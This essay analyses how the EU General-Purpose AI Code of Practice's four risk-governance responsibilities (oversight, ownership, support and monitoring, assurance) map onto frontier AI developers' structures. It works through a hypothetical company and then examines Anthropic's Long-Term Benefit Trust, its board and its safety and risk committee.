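# How the EU Code's oversight roles fit the governance bodies of frontier AI developers

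## What the EU Code asks for: four responsibilities for systemic risk

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that supply large AI models in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code) is meant for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Most of its ten commitments deal with models, tests, security and reports. Commitment 8 deals with who supervises the company's handling of risk, who manages the risk, who monitors that work, and who tells the supervisors whether it is good enough.

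The companies already have governing bodies, some of them unusual. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares in the company elects a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit foundation's board oversees safety. Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, uses internal councils. The companies set up these bodies for their own purposes, so how well each one matches the Code's four responsibilities depends on the exact wording of the companies' documents and the Code.

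### The AI Act and the legal status of the Code

The binding rules are in the AI Act, the EU regulation that entered into force in August 2024. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has such capabilities. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under these rules, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

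Article 55(1) gives such providers four duties. In the summary by CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, they must evaluate their models to identify and mitigate systemic risks, assess and mitigate those risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep their models secure both physically and against cyberattack. This list does not include boards or reporting lines. The Code adds them and cites Article 55(1) and recital 114 of the Act as the legal basis for Commitment 8.

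Article 55(2), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, gives providers three ways to show that they meet these duties. They may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one receives a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities initially assume that it complies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which the Commission then assesses.

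Only the standards bring a presumption of conformity. CSET also applied the phrase to the Code, explaining that regulators would take adherence as a demonstration of compliance. Article 55(2) does not support this, and the opening objectives in the final text of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories, the providers that have signed, gain something more modest, which the European Commission described as a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than providers have when they prove compliance in other ways. Providers may sign at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and some large developers have declined. The Act still binds those that declined, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, gained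 its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Four responsibilities and five levels

In Measure 8.1, Signatories undertake to define clearly who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Their definitions must cover at least four responsibilities:

- Oversight is the supervision of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
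- Ownership is the management of the risks themselves, of the processes for dealing with them, and of the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring means helping with those processes and keeping watch on how well they run.
- Assurance means telling the supervisors whether the processes are adequate. It comes from inside the company and, "as appropriate", from outside as well.

Signatories then spread these responsibilities over five levels of the organisation:

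1. the supervisory side of the management body, for which a council, a board or some similar body may stand in if it is suitable and independent;
2. the executive side of the management body;
3. the teams that do the operational work;
4. people inside the company who provide assurance, such as internal auditors, where it has them;
5. outsiders who provide assurance, such as an auditing firm, where it uses them.

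The scheme resembles the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model, which is familiar in banking. In that model, the managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate risk function supports and challenges them, internal auditors examine the work of both, and a governing body oversees them all. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) listed the model by name as one way of fulfilling the measure.

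Signatories allocate the responsibilities "as suitable for the Signatories' governance structure and organisational complexity", and the sentence does not tie any responsibility to a particular level. A company could meet the duty with an arrangement the drafters did not anticipate, as long as it defines the responsibilities clearly and the arrangement suits its structure and complexity.

Alongside this general duty, the drafters set out an optional safe harbour. The measure "is presumed to be fulfilled" if a Signatory adopts all of a list of four specific arrangements, one for each responsibility. A company that misses one item loses the presumption for the whole measure and has to explain why its own allocation is clear and suitable, which it may well be able to do. The list applies "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models". This qualification gives companies limited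 room, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, which excludes convenience as a reason.

The presumption in Measure 8.1 is separate from the Act's presumption of conformity. A company that benefits from the Measure 8.1 presumption is presumed to have complied with only that measure of the Code. Complying with the whole Code is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the company meets Article 55. The Code does not specify what would overturn the presumption in Measure 8.1, but if "presumption" has its ordinary legal meaning, the AI Office could still show that an arrangement exists only on paper.

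### The conditions of the presumption

For oversight, the company must have made a specific committee on the supervisory side of its management body, such as a risk or audit committee, responsible for supervising its systemic risk management. Alternatively, it may choose "one or multiple suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)". The condition sets no rules on the committee's size or membership and does not require it to have the power to stop a release. The oversight covers the company's processes and measures in general, so a body that reviews only individual launches, and not the methods the company uses to judge them, would cover only part of the task.

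Ownership belongs to suitable members of the executive side who also run the activities that may give rise to the risk, "such as research and product development". Samwald and colleagues give Head of Research and Head of Product as examples. The idea is that whoever produces a risk should answer for it. These executives must have given lower-level responsibilities to operational managers who oversee parts of the work, such as a single research domain or product. In a complex organisation, responsibility may pass down through further layers.

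Support and monitoring must be assigned to at least one member of the executive side. Here the drafters reversed the rule, so this person "must not also be responsible" for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk. Their examples are a Chief Risk Officer and a Vice President, Safety & Security Framework. The job includes conducting risk assessments, not just advising. The rule would fail its purpose if the executive who builds a model also signed off the assessment of its dangers, however conscientious that person was.

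For assurance, a relevant party must be responsible for reporting on whether the company's whole process for finding, judging and reducing risk is adequate. This party could be a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit or a relevant sub-committee, and it must report to the supervisory side of the management body or to another suitable independent body. An internal audit function "or equivalent" supports it, together with external assurance as appropriate. Assurance is broader than an outside laboratory's tests for dangerous abilities, which provide evidence only about the model tested.

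Smaller firms get easier terms on three of the four conditions, but not on ownership. These terms apply to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), two EU categories for firms below certain limits of staff and turnover. Such a firm may give the main responsibility for oversight to a single member of the supervisory side instead of a committee. For support and monitoring, it needs at least one individual on the executive side with that task. The sentence for smaller firms does not repeat the ban on also running research, and it is arguable whether the ban still applies. In place of an audit function, the supervisory side periodically assesses the risk processes itself, for instance by approving the company's assessment of its Safety and Security Framework, the document in which each Signatory describes how it manages systemic risk.

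### The management body and the American board

Much of this depends on the term "management body". The glossary defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with the power to perform two functions. The executive function is to set the organisation's strategy, objectives and direction and to manage it day to day. The supervisory function is to oversee and monitor executive decisions. Depending on national law, different people within one body or distinct parts of that body may perform the two functions.

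The definition has to cover countries that organise companies differently. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a separate supervisory board that oversees it, so each function has its own board. An American company has one board of directors, which supervises and meets perhaps every month or two, while officers such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer manage the company. The chief executive usually sits on the board too, and is often the only officer who does.

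The outside directors, and any committee they form, are the management body in its supervisory function. The executive function is harder to match to a company's structure. On a strict reading, "a corporate organ" means the board, which excludes officers who are not directors. The board appoints these officers and they work under its authority, but they are employees of the company, not an organ of it.

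On this strict reading, a company with only one executive on its board could never meet the presumption. The risk owner must run research or product development, and the person in charge of support and monitoring must not, so a chief executive who is responsible for everything cannot fill both roles. The drafters are unlikely to have meant this, since they name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in their statement as examples of the models they had in view, and all three come from American companies.

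The job titles in Measure 8.1 support the same conclusion. A Head of Research is seldom a director of an American company, and a vice president almost never is. The executive function is therefore better read as including senior officers who help manage the whole company day to day, whether or not they sit on the board.

How far down the hierarchy this goes remains uncertain. The drafters place "operational managers" below the executive side, and some vice presidents are little more than operational managers. A title alone doesn't settle whether someone is on the executive side, because the glossary's criterion is whether the person takes part in setting the company's direction and running it.

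### Contested readings: independence, trusts and parent companies

The phrase "suitable independent body" matters most for companies with unusual structures, but the glossary does not define it. The nearest entry is "independent external", which describes a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, and that reaches its conclusions free from the Signatory's control. If that standard also applied to oversight bodies, no internal council could qualify, nor could a trust or foundation that depends on the company for money.

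The wording of Measure 8.1 counts against such a strict test. It refers to "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body". "Another" makes sense only if the drafters also considered the supervisory side of a board to be an independent body, and a board is an organ of the company, which pays its members. The drafters also left out "external", a word they use elsewhere for model evaluators and security reviewers. "Independent" more naturally means independent of the executives being supervised. On that reading, a council of outsiders could qualify even if the company pays for its work, but a council of the executives who run research could not, because they would be supervising themselves. Senior staff from the legal, policy or safety departments are an intermediate case, because they do not run research but their careers may depend on people who do.

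A body has the oversight role if the company has made it responsible for overseeing its risk management processes. A trust that elects directors would have a good claim to this role if its mandate covered those processes and it received regular reports on them. If it could only appoint directors, its claim would be weak, because choosing the people who oversee risk is different from overseeing it. This is so even though the power to appoint directors may give the trust more influence over the company than any committee has.

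If the Signatory is a subsidiary, a committee of its parent company's board is not part of the Signatory's management body, so it can fill the oversight role only as a suitable independent body. In its favour, the committee sits above the executives it oversees, and the parent may be able to replace them. But it may depend on those executives for all its information, or its members may also sit on the subsidiary's board, in which case it is debatable how much independence their seats on the parent's committee add. The Code has no rule on overlapping membership.

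Which case applies depends on which legal entity is the provider. The AI Act defines a provider, roughly, as the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A corporate group may do research in one company, hold its intellectual property in another and contract with European customers through a third. Providers join the Code by completing and signing a form, as the European Commission explains. If the parent signs, a committee of its board meets the oversight condition directly, but if the subsidiary signs, the same committee has to qualify as an independent body. At a large conglomerate, the audit committee clearly fits the wording, but AI models may be one of dozens of items on its agenda, and it may be hard to establish whether the company has given the committee this particular responsibility.

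Signatories have two sources of guidance for disputes of this kind. In the recitals, they agree to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office. This favours substance over form, so a body that understands the subject should fare better than an uninformed one with a more fitting name. Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code coherently.

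### From the third draft to the final text

The alternative of an independent body was a late addition to the presumption for oversight. The Code went through several drafts between 2024 and July 2025, and the third draft, of March 2025, already had the four responsibilities, then under the number II.10. It had sixteen commitments on safety and security where the final text has ten. Oliver and colleagues reported complaints that the commitment on responsibilities in the second draft had been too prescriptive, partly because some readers took its key performance indicators as compulsory. The drafters dropped those indicators throughout the third draft. They then introduced the structure that survives in the final text, with a general goal followed by specific but not exclusive ways of reaching it. The main differences between March and July are these:

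| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the presumption | Follow any one of four outside standards or models, or adopt all the listed arrangements | Adopt all the listed arrangements, "as appropriate" for the risks |
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory side | Such a committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies |
| Ownership | Managing systemic risks | The same, with the risk processes and the response to serious incidents added |
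| Support and monitoring | One executive, with a central risk function in support | At least one executive, whose work includes risk assessments; no central risk function |
| Assurance | An internal audit function independent of the executive side and in line with industry best practice | An internal audit function "or equivalent", with "appropriate" activities |
| Easier terms | SMEs | SMEs and SMCs |

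The drafters explained in March that they wanted the commitment to suit different types of organisation, and that boards and councils could fill the supervisory role "where appropriate". At the time, the general duty reflected this but the presumption did not, so a company that relied on a council for oversight would have had to argue that its arrangement complied. Since July, such a company can claim the presumption if its council is suitable and independent. This is the most important change for companies with a trust, a foundation or an internal council.

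The July text weakens assurance by dropping the audit rule. The March text required internal audit to be organisationally independent of the executives and to follow best practice, for which the drafters pointed to the Institute's Global Internal Audit Standards. A company whose auditors answer to the chief executive would not have qualified for the presumption under that text. Under the July text, it can argue that it has an audit function, or an equivalent, and that the function's activities are appropriate.

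Other changes made the text stricter. The March draft allowed a company to gain the presumption, possibly without any board committee, by following the Three Lines Model or the relevant part of a general guide to risk management (ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 or the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST). The final text drops this route and has only a recital in which Signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the Code's provisions. The final text also makes the owners of risk responsible for responding to serious incidents, a task the March draft assigned to no one.

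### Resources, and what the company must write down

Under Measure 8.2, Signatories ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to everyone who holds one of the responsibilities, on a scale appropriate to the systemic risks. These resources are people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. Testing a large model takes a good deal of computing time, and safety staff compete for it with the teams that train the next model. Measure 8.2 does not allow another independent body to oversee resources instead, so a company that relies on a trust or a parent's committee for oversight still needs its own management body to do this. Measure 8.3 commits Signatories to a healthy risk culture, with signs such as staff who feel able to raise concerns and a ban on retaliation against those who report systemic risks to the authorities.

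Under Measure 1.1, the company must also describe in its Framework how it has allocated responsibility for its processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The company must confirm the Framework, which means obtaining any approvals its own governance procedures require, at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. It must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The company also writes a Model Report for each model. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain how the company decided to proceed with developing, releasing or using the model, including whether outside parties influenced the decision, and whether and how independent evaluators did.

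Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the Code does not reserve that decision for the risk owner, the monitor or the oversight body. Two companies could therefore both satisfy Commitment 8 even if one requires board approval for each release and the other lets its chief executive release models and inform the board later. The AI Office would see the difference in their Model Reports.

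The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. A company may have described a complete set of responsibilities to the AI Office but published only some of them, so a gap in its published material is weak evidence that it has not assigned a responsibility.

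### An invented company and three verdicts

Public evidence about a company's arrangement can support one of three verdicts on each responsibility. The arrangement *fits* if the evidence shows that it meets the relevant condition of the presumption. It is *arguable* if the evidence shows this only on a reading that a reasonable person could contest. It is *not shown* if the evidence does not settle the matter, usually because the company has published too little. None of these verdicts means that the company has broken the Code, since a company can fulfil the general duty without the presumption.

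An imaginary American developer has nine directors, eight of them outsiders and the ninth its chief executive. A safety lead reports to the head of research, who reports to the chief executive. According to the company's website, the full board reviews a safety report twice a year. Its published Framework makes the head of research accountable for systemic risk and names the team leaders who manage particular risks, such as biological threats and cyberattacks, from day to day. The safety lead's team writes the risk assessments, and the company hires outside experts to test each new model. It has published nothing about internal audit.

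Whether the company meets the oversight responsibility is arguable. It has no specific committee for this, so it would have to claim that its full board is a "suitable independent body". Eight of the nine members are outsiders, and the drafters mention boards as an example of such a body. But the Code offers that option as an alternative to a specific committee, and the demand for a committee would have no effect if the full board always qualified. The chief executive's seat on the board further weakens the claim.

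The company meets the Code's condition on systemic risk ownership. The Code gives Head of Research as an example of an owner, so it does not matter that this officer is not a director. The Framework explicitly assigns the responsibility, and the team leaders are the operational managers the condition refers to.

The safety lead is the difficult case. She does not run research or product development, so she literally meets the condition for support and monitoring, and the final wording does not address reporting lines. Still, she may be too junior to belong to the executive side. She also monitors the work of the person who sets her budget and judges her performance. Measure 8.3 lists "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk among the signs of a healthy risk culture, and the rule that the Code be interpreted in light of its purpose also weighs against her position. The company could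 argue that she qualifies, but the argument is weak. If it had also given this responsibility to the head of research, it would fail the condition under any reading, because the text forbids combining the two roles.

The outside experts test models, but their reports do not show whether anyone provides assurance by examining the company's processes as a whole and reporting on them to the directors.

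Since its arrangement clearly fits only one of the four responsibilities, the company cannot safely rely on the presumption and would have to defend the arrangement as suitable for its structure. If it were an SME, it would have less to change. The board could name one outside director for oversight, the safety lead would need only a clear place on the executive side, and the board's twice-yearly review might be enough for assurance if it covered the risk processes as well as the models. A company that is not an SME has more to do, though two of the changes are easy. The board can form a committee of outside directors with a written mandate for systemic risk, and the chief executive can bring the safety lead into the executive team and have her report to someone other than the head of research. Assurance may be even easier to fix, since the company could already have an internal auditor who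 does this work but isn't mentioned in its published documents.

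## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the board of directors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two bodies with a claim to the oversight responsibility. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who own no part of the company and can elect most of its directors. The board of directors has a safety and risk committee. The Code's condition for oversight depends on what a body has to supervise. For both bodies, this is harder to find out than who the members are.

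Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests alongside the stockholders' financial ones. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its first public sale of shares, lists those other interests as the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic filed the document on 26 October 2026, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering changed who votes on what, so some facts about the company's governance are true only before or only after it.

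### A stockholder with no financial stake

The directors of an American corporation answer to its stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. The PBC form allows directors to consider the public interest, but nobody who represents the public can replace directors who neglect that interest. In its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gave this as its reason for setting up the Trust.

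Anthropic created a new class of shares, Class T, for the Trust alone. These shares let the Trust elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. They carry no right to profits and generally no vote on anything else. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to elect directors willing to do so.

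The Trust's lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust is a "purpose trust". In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees fail them. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, and this Trust's aim mirrors the company's own. Delaware law allows such a trust to name who may enforce it, and the trust agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley and colleagues do not mention any right for the public to enforce it.

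The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees have since elected their own successors for one-year terms. Trustees can evidently serve more than one term, because the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has been a trustee from the start. Shah led the Clinton Health Access Initiative when the Trust began. Before the trustees appoint anyone, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) repeated this rule in January when it announced a new trustee.

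The Trust has two sources of information about the company. The company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain board actions that could significantly change the business or organisation. A separate agreement allows the trustees to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit.

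### How stockholders can amend the Trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to make important changes to the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would increase as the Trust's power grew.

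Neither account gave the size of the supermajority. An entry in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts it at 85% of the voting power from November 2025, based on an older version of the certificate. A second Longterm Wiki entry gives 75%, excluding the Trust's own stock, as one of two alternative routes for the preceding period. A language model checked both entries, so the figures deserve some caution.

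By the autumn of 2026 the certificate had changed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) examined the version in force on 7 October, a few weeks before the filing, and found no clause that allowed other stockholders to override the Trust. One clause allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops inferred that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, and expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again just before the offering.

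The offering created new classes of stock. The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC, hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. Other employees receive Class E stock, which carries a vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the registration document that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Class E stock must carry a vote on changes to the Trust.

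Several of the underlying agreements were still private in early October. The trust agreement was not public, loops noted, and the Trust did not have to make public filings about it. Outsiders knew the agreement on access to information from the lawyers' summary. The Investors' Rights Agreement, which probably gives some powers to the director elected by investors, was also private. Outsiders therefore depended on Anthropic and its lawyers to describe, for example, what trustees must discuss with the company and when it may withhold information from them.

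### Trustees and directors in 2026

The membership of both bodies changed several times during the year. On 21 January Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust, and two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left. On 13 February Anthropic (2026) announced that Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft chief financial officer and White House official, had joined the board. The board then had six directors, of whom the Trust had chosen three: Liddell, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Jay Kreps.

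Later in the year, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board, four of seven. The Trust had lost its majority of sitting directors by 7 October, when loops's list no longer included Kreps and showed one of the Trust's four seats as vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

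| Seats | Who elected them before the offering | Directors on 7 October 2026 | Who elects them after the offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The Trust |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC |
| 1 | Preferred stockholders (investors) | Yasmin Razavi | Stockholders generally, with 50.1% of the vote held by Founder LLC |

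According to the registration document, the Class T directors constitute a majority of the *authorised* members of the board. This was true in October even though the vacancy left the Trust without a majority of the directors in office. The Trust can restore its majority at any time by filling the seat.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee on 9 July. Anthropic said he would also contribute to its economic research. Cuéllar left the Trust less than a year after joining it and became Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. Anthropic said the Trust would choose a successor by its normal process. On 21 October Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined the Trust, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He joined Bernanke,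 Shah (who remained chair) and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. That makes four known trustees, while the intended number is five, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Cuéllar's move did not break the rule on financial stakes, because he left the Trust before he joined the company. But it makes the Trust look less independent. Trustees elect the directors who supervise the executives, so a trustee who hopes to work for those executives has a reason not to displease them. Anthropic did not mention any waiting period between the two roles.

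### Whether electing directors amounts to oversight

Anthropic's Trust appoints and removes directors, but this power alone is not oversight in the Code's sense. The directors appoint and monitor the managers, so the Trust is one step removed from the risk processes that an overseer has to supervise.

The Trust seems to do more than elect directors. In January Anthropic said that the Trust also advises the board and the leadership on how to mitigate the risks of advanced AI. In July it said that the trustees advise on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's potential risks and effects on society. It gave much the same description when it announced Fontaine's appointment. The Trust also seems to have a role under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. According to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, under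 version 3.0 of the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports, which the company then shares with the board and the Trust, along with the reviewers' feedback.

If that secondhand summary is accurate, the Trust regularly receives much of what an overseer needs. On a generous reading, the Trust is therefore a "suitable independent body". Its members have no financial stake, do not run research, and choose their own successors. They can ask for information beyond the company's reports, and if they dislike what they learn, they can replace most of the board, a stronger sanction than most committees have. A group of trustees is also similar to a council, one of the Code's own examples. Anthropic also connected the Trust with risk processes in its 2023 announcement, saying that the Trust could ensure that leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models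 carefully for catastrophic risks.

The case against starts from Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust. When Narasimhan joined the board, Shah described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its public purpose. In 2023 the company wrote that it "will continue to be overseen by its board", which it expected to make the important decisions about AI. It expected the Trust to deal mainly with long-range questions and not to intervene in day-to-day decisions. Neither account makes the trustees responsible for checking whether the company's risk assessments are sound.

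The Trust's receipt of reports does not settle the question either. According to Conservative Free Press, the Trust receives them after the executives have approved them. A supervisor could receive reports this way, but would also be expected to question the methods, ask for changes and check whether the executives made them. The trustees may do all of this in their advisory role. Their right to advance notice, the firmest right described in 2023, covers changes to the corporation and its business and has no stated connection with models or risk assessments.

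The trustees' suitability is also open to question. One of the first five, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The four trustees known in October 2026 come from global health, economics, national security and physics. Commenting on the registration document, Mowshowitz wrote that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A body of generalists can oversee risk if it has expert staff or advisers, as many bank boards do. The trustees have the right to request company resources for this purpose, but how far they have used it is not public.

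The Code accepts independent bodies in the oversight role, so the argument that only the board or one of its committees can fill it is too strict. That argument is based on the board's legal authority over the managers. The board can call them to account and dismiss the chief executive, whereas the trustees have no such authority over any employee. The argument is stronger for Anthropic specifically, because the company says that its board does the overseeing. Even if the Trust qualified, the board would still have to oversee resources under Measure 8.2.

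It is arguable whether the Trust alone fills the oversight role. Its case would be much stronger if the trustees had a written duty to review the company's risk processes at set intervals and a right to see reports before decisions are made, not only afterwards.

### Doubts about the Trust's power

Outside critics have worried less about the Trust's mandate than about whether it could act against the wishes of others with power in the company. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum before the share offering, made the main argument, which was that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. The company had therefore never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

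Anthropic explained its reasons for the override in 2023. It called the Trust an experiment and said that few people get such a design right the first time, so the company needed a way to correct mistakes even if the trustees objected. The rising supermajority was meant to protect the Trust as the stakes grew. In the 2026 filing, the company said that its provisions for a future without Class T stock were intended to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock, the directors would have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

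These replies explain why an override exists, but they don't answer the complaint about secrecy. To judge how easily stockholders can remove the Trust, outsiders need the voting thresholds and the list of groups that must agree. An 85% threshold would be very hard to reach if the votes were spread among many investors. The protection is weaker if the founders and employees can reach the threshold together, since they work in the same company and may often agree.

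The offering has changed which stockholders could threaten the Trust. Investors were the obvious threat when critics first examined it, because they might want to remove it if it held back profits. Anthropic has since given its strategic business partners mostly Class N stock, which has no ordinary vote, and holders of the publicly traded Class A stock have less than half of the general vote. This makes it harder for investors to abolish the Trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees now have the power to overrule it.

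This matters for the Code because an oversight body has to supervise the executives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, both belong to Founder LLC, where each continuing founder has one vote. Neither can overrule the Trust alone, and the seven founders together cannot do so without the employees. But the two executives still hold part of the power to change their supervisors' powers, which weakens the claim that the Trust is independent.

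Employees may not take the Trust's side either. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) draws a comparison with OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Anthropic's Trust has a clearer legal basis for changing the board than a single vote of directors would give it, but it has never had to rely on that basis in a public dispute. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share offering to put more pressure on the structure.

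The Trust was also slow to use the power it had. If the phase-in ended in November 2024, as Longterm Wiki reports, the trustees could have elected a majority of the board more than a year before they did. In February 2026 they had chosen only half of the sitting directors, and by October they were back at half because of the vacancy. The delay may have an innocent explanation, such as a long search for good candidates, and Anthropic has always said it expected the Trust to leave ordinary business alone. But until a serious disagreement arises, outsiders cannot tell whether the Trust rarely needs to intervene or is unable to.

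The balance of power would shift if enough founders left. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins once fewer than three founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. After that, the company redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so ordinary stockholders could replace only part of it in any year. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from that point. For now, the founders are the largest voting bloc on general matters, and the Trust's main influence comes through its four board seats.

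### The board's safety and risk committee

The simplest way to meet the Code's oversight condition is through a specific committee on the supervisory side of the management body. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which Reuters reported on at the time of the October filing. Its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust and neither a company executive. If Anthropic, PBC, the Delaware company that sold the shares, is also the Signatory, the committee belongs to the Signatory's own management body and does not have to qualify as an independent body.

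The Code allows a committee of two, and its members need not be specialists. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, which is relevant to judging whether safety processes work. Liddell has experience in finance and government. Neither specializes in the risks of AI, and Narasimhan also runs a large company, so the committee probably relies a good deal on what Anthropic's staff prepare for it.

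Other features of the board are less favourable to independent supervision. Daniela Amodei is both its chair and the company's president. Because the Trust elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's usual requirements, including an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put her on its nominating committee. However, the Code's condition refers to the committee that oversees systemic risk rather than the whole board, and no executive sits on the safety and risk committee. Hastings, the lead independent director, is also a counterweight to the founders on the board.

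The committee's mandate remains uncertain because the Reuters report gives its name and members but not its terms of reference. The name suggests that Anthropic's board wanted it to deal with dangers from the company's models, and it would be odd for a safety committee at an AI developer to ignore them. Even so, the committee might review the company's entire system for assessing and mitigating risk, only receive briefings on major model releases, or divide its time among security, legal exposure and the ordinary risks of a large business. It meets the condition only if it is responsible for the company's systemic risk processes.

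The verdict on Anthropic's oversight is therefore **arguable**, although the case for the committee is much stronger than the case for the Trust. The committee has the right place in the company and suitable members, and only its scope is in doubt. A charter making it responsible for supervising Anthropic's systemic risk management would change the verdict to *fits*, without any change to the Trust. Anthropic may already have such a charter and may have told the AI Office about it in its Framework.

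Anthropic could also assign the role to both bodies, since the Code does not require a single overseer. The committee would supervise the processes and report to the full board, while the Trust would continue to receive risk reports and judge whether the directors were doing their job. This would make good use of the Trust's unusual power, because the trustees could act against directors who neglected their supervision. They could do so only if they knew enough about the committee's work to notice.

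## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer, executives and internal review

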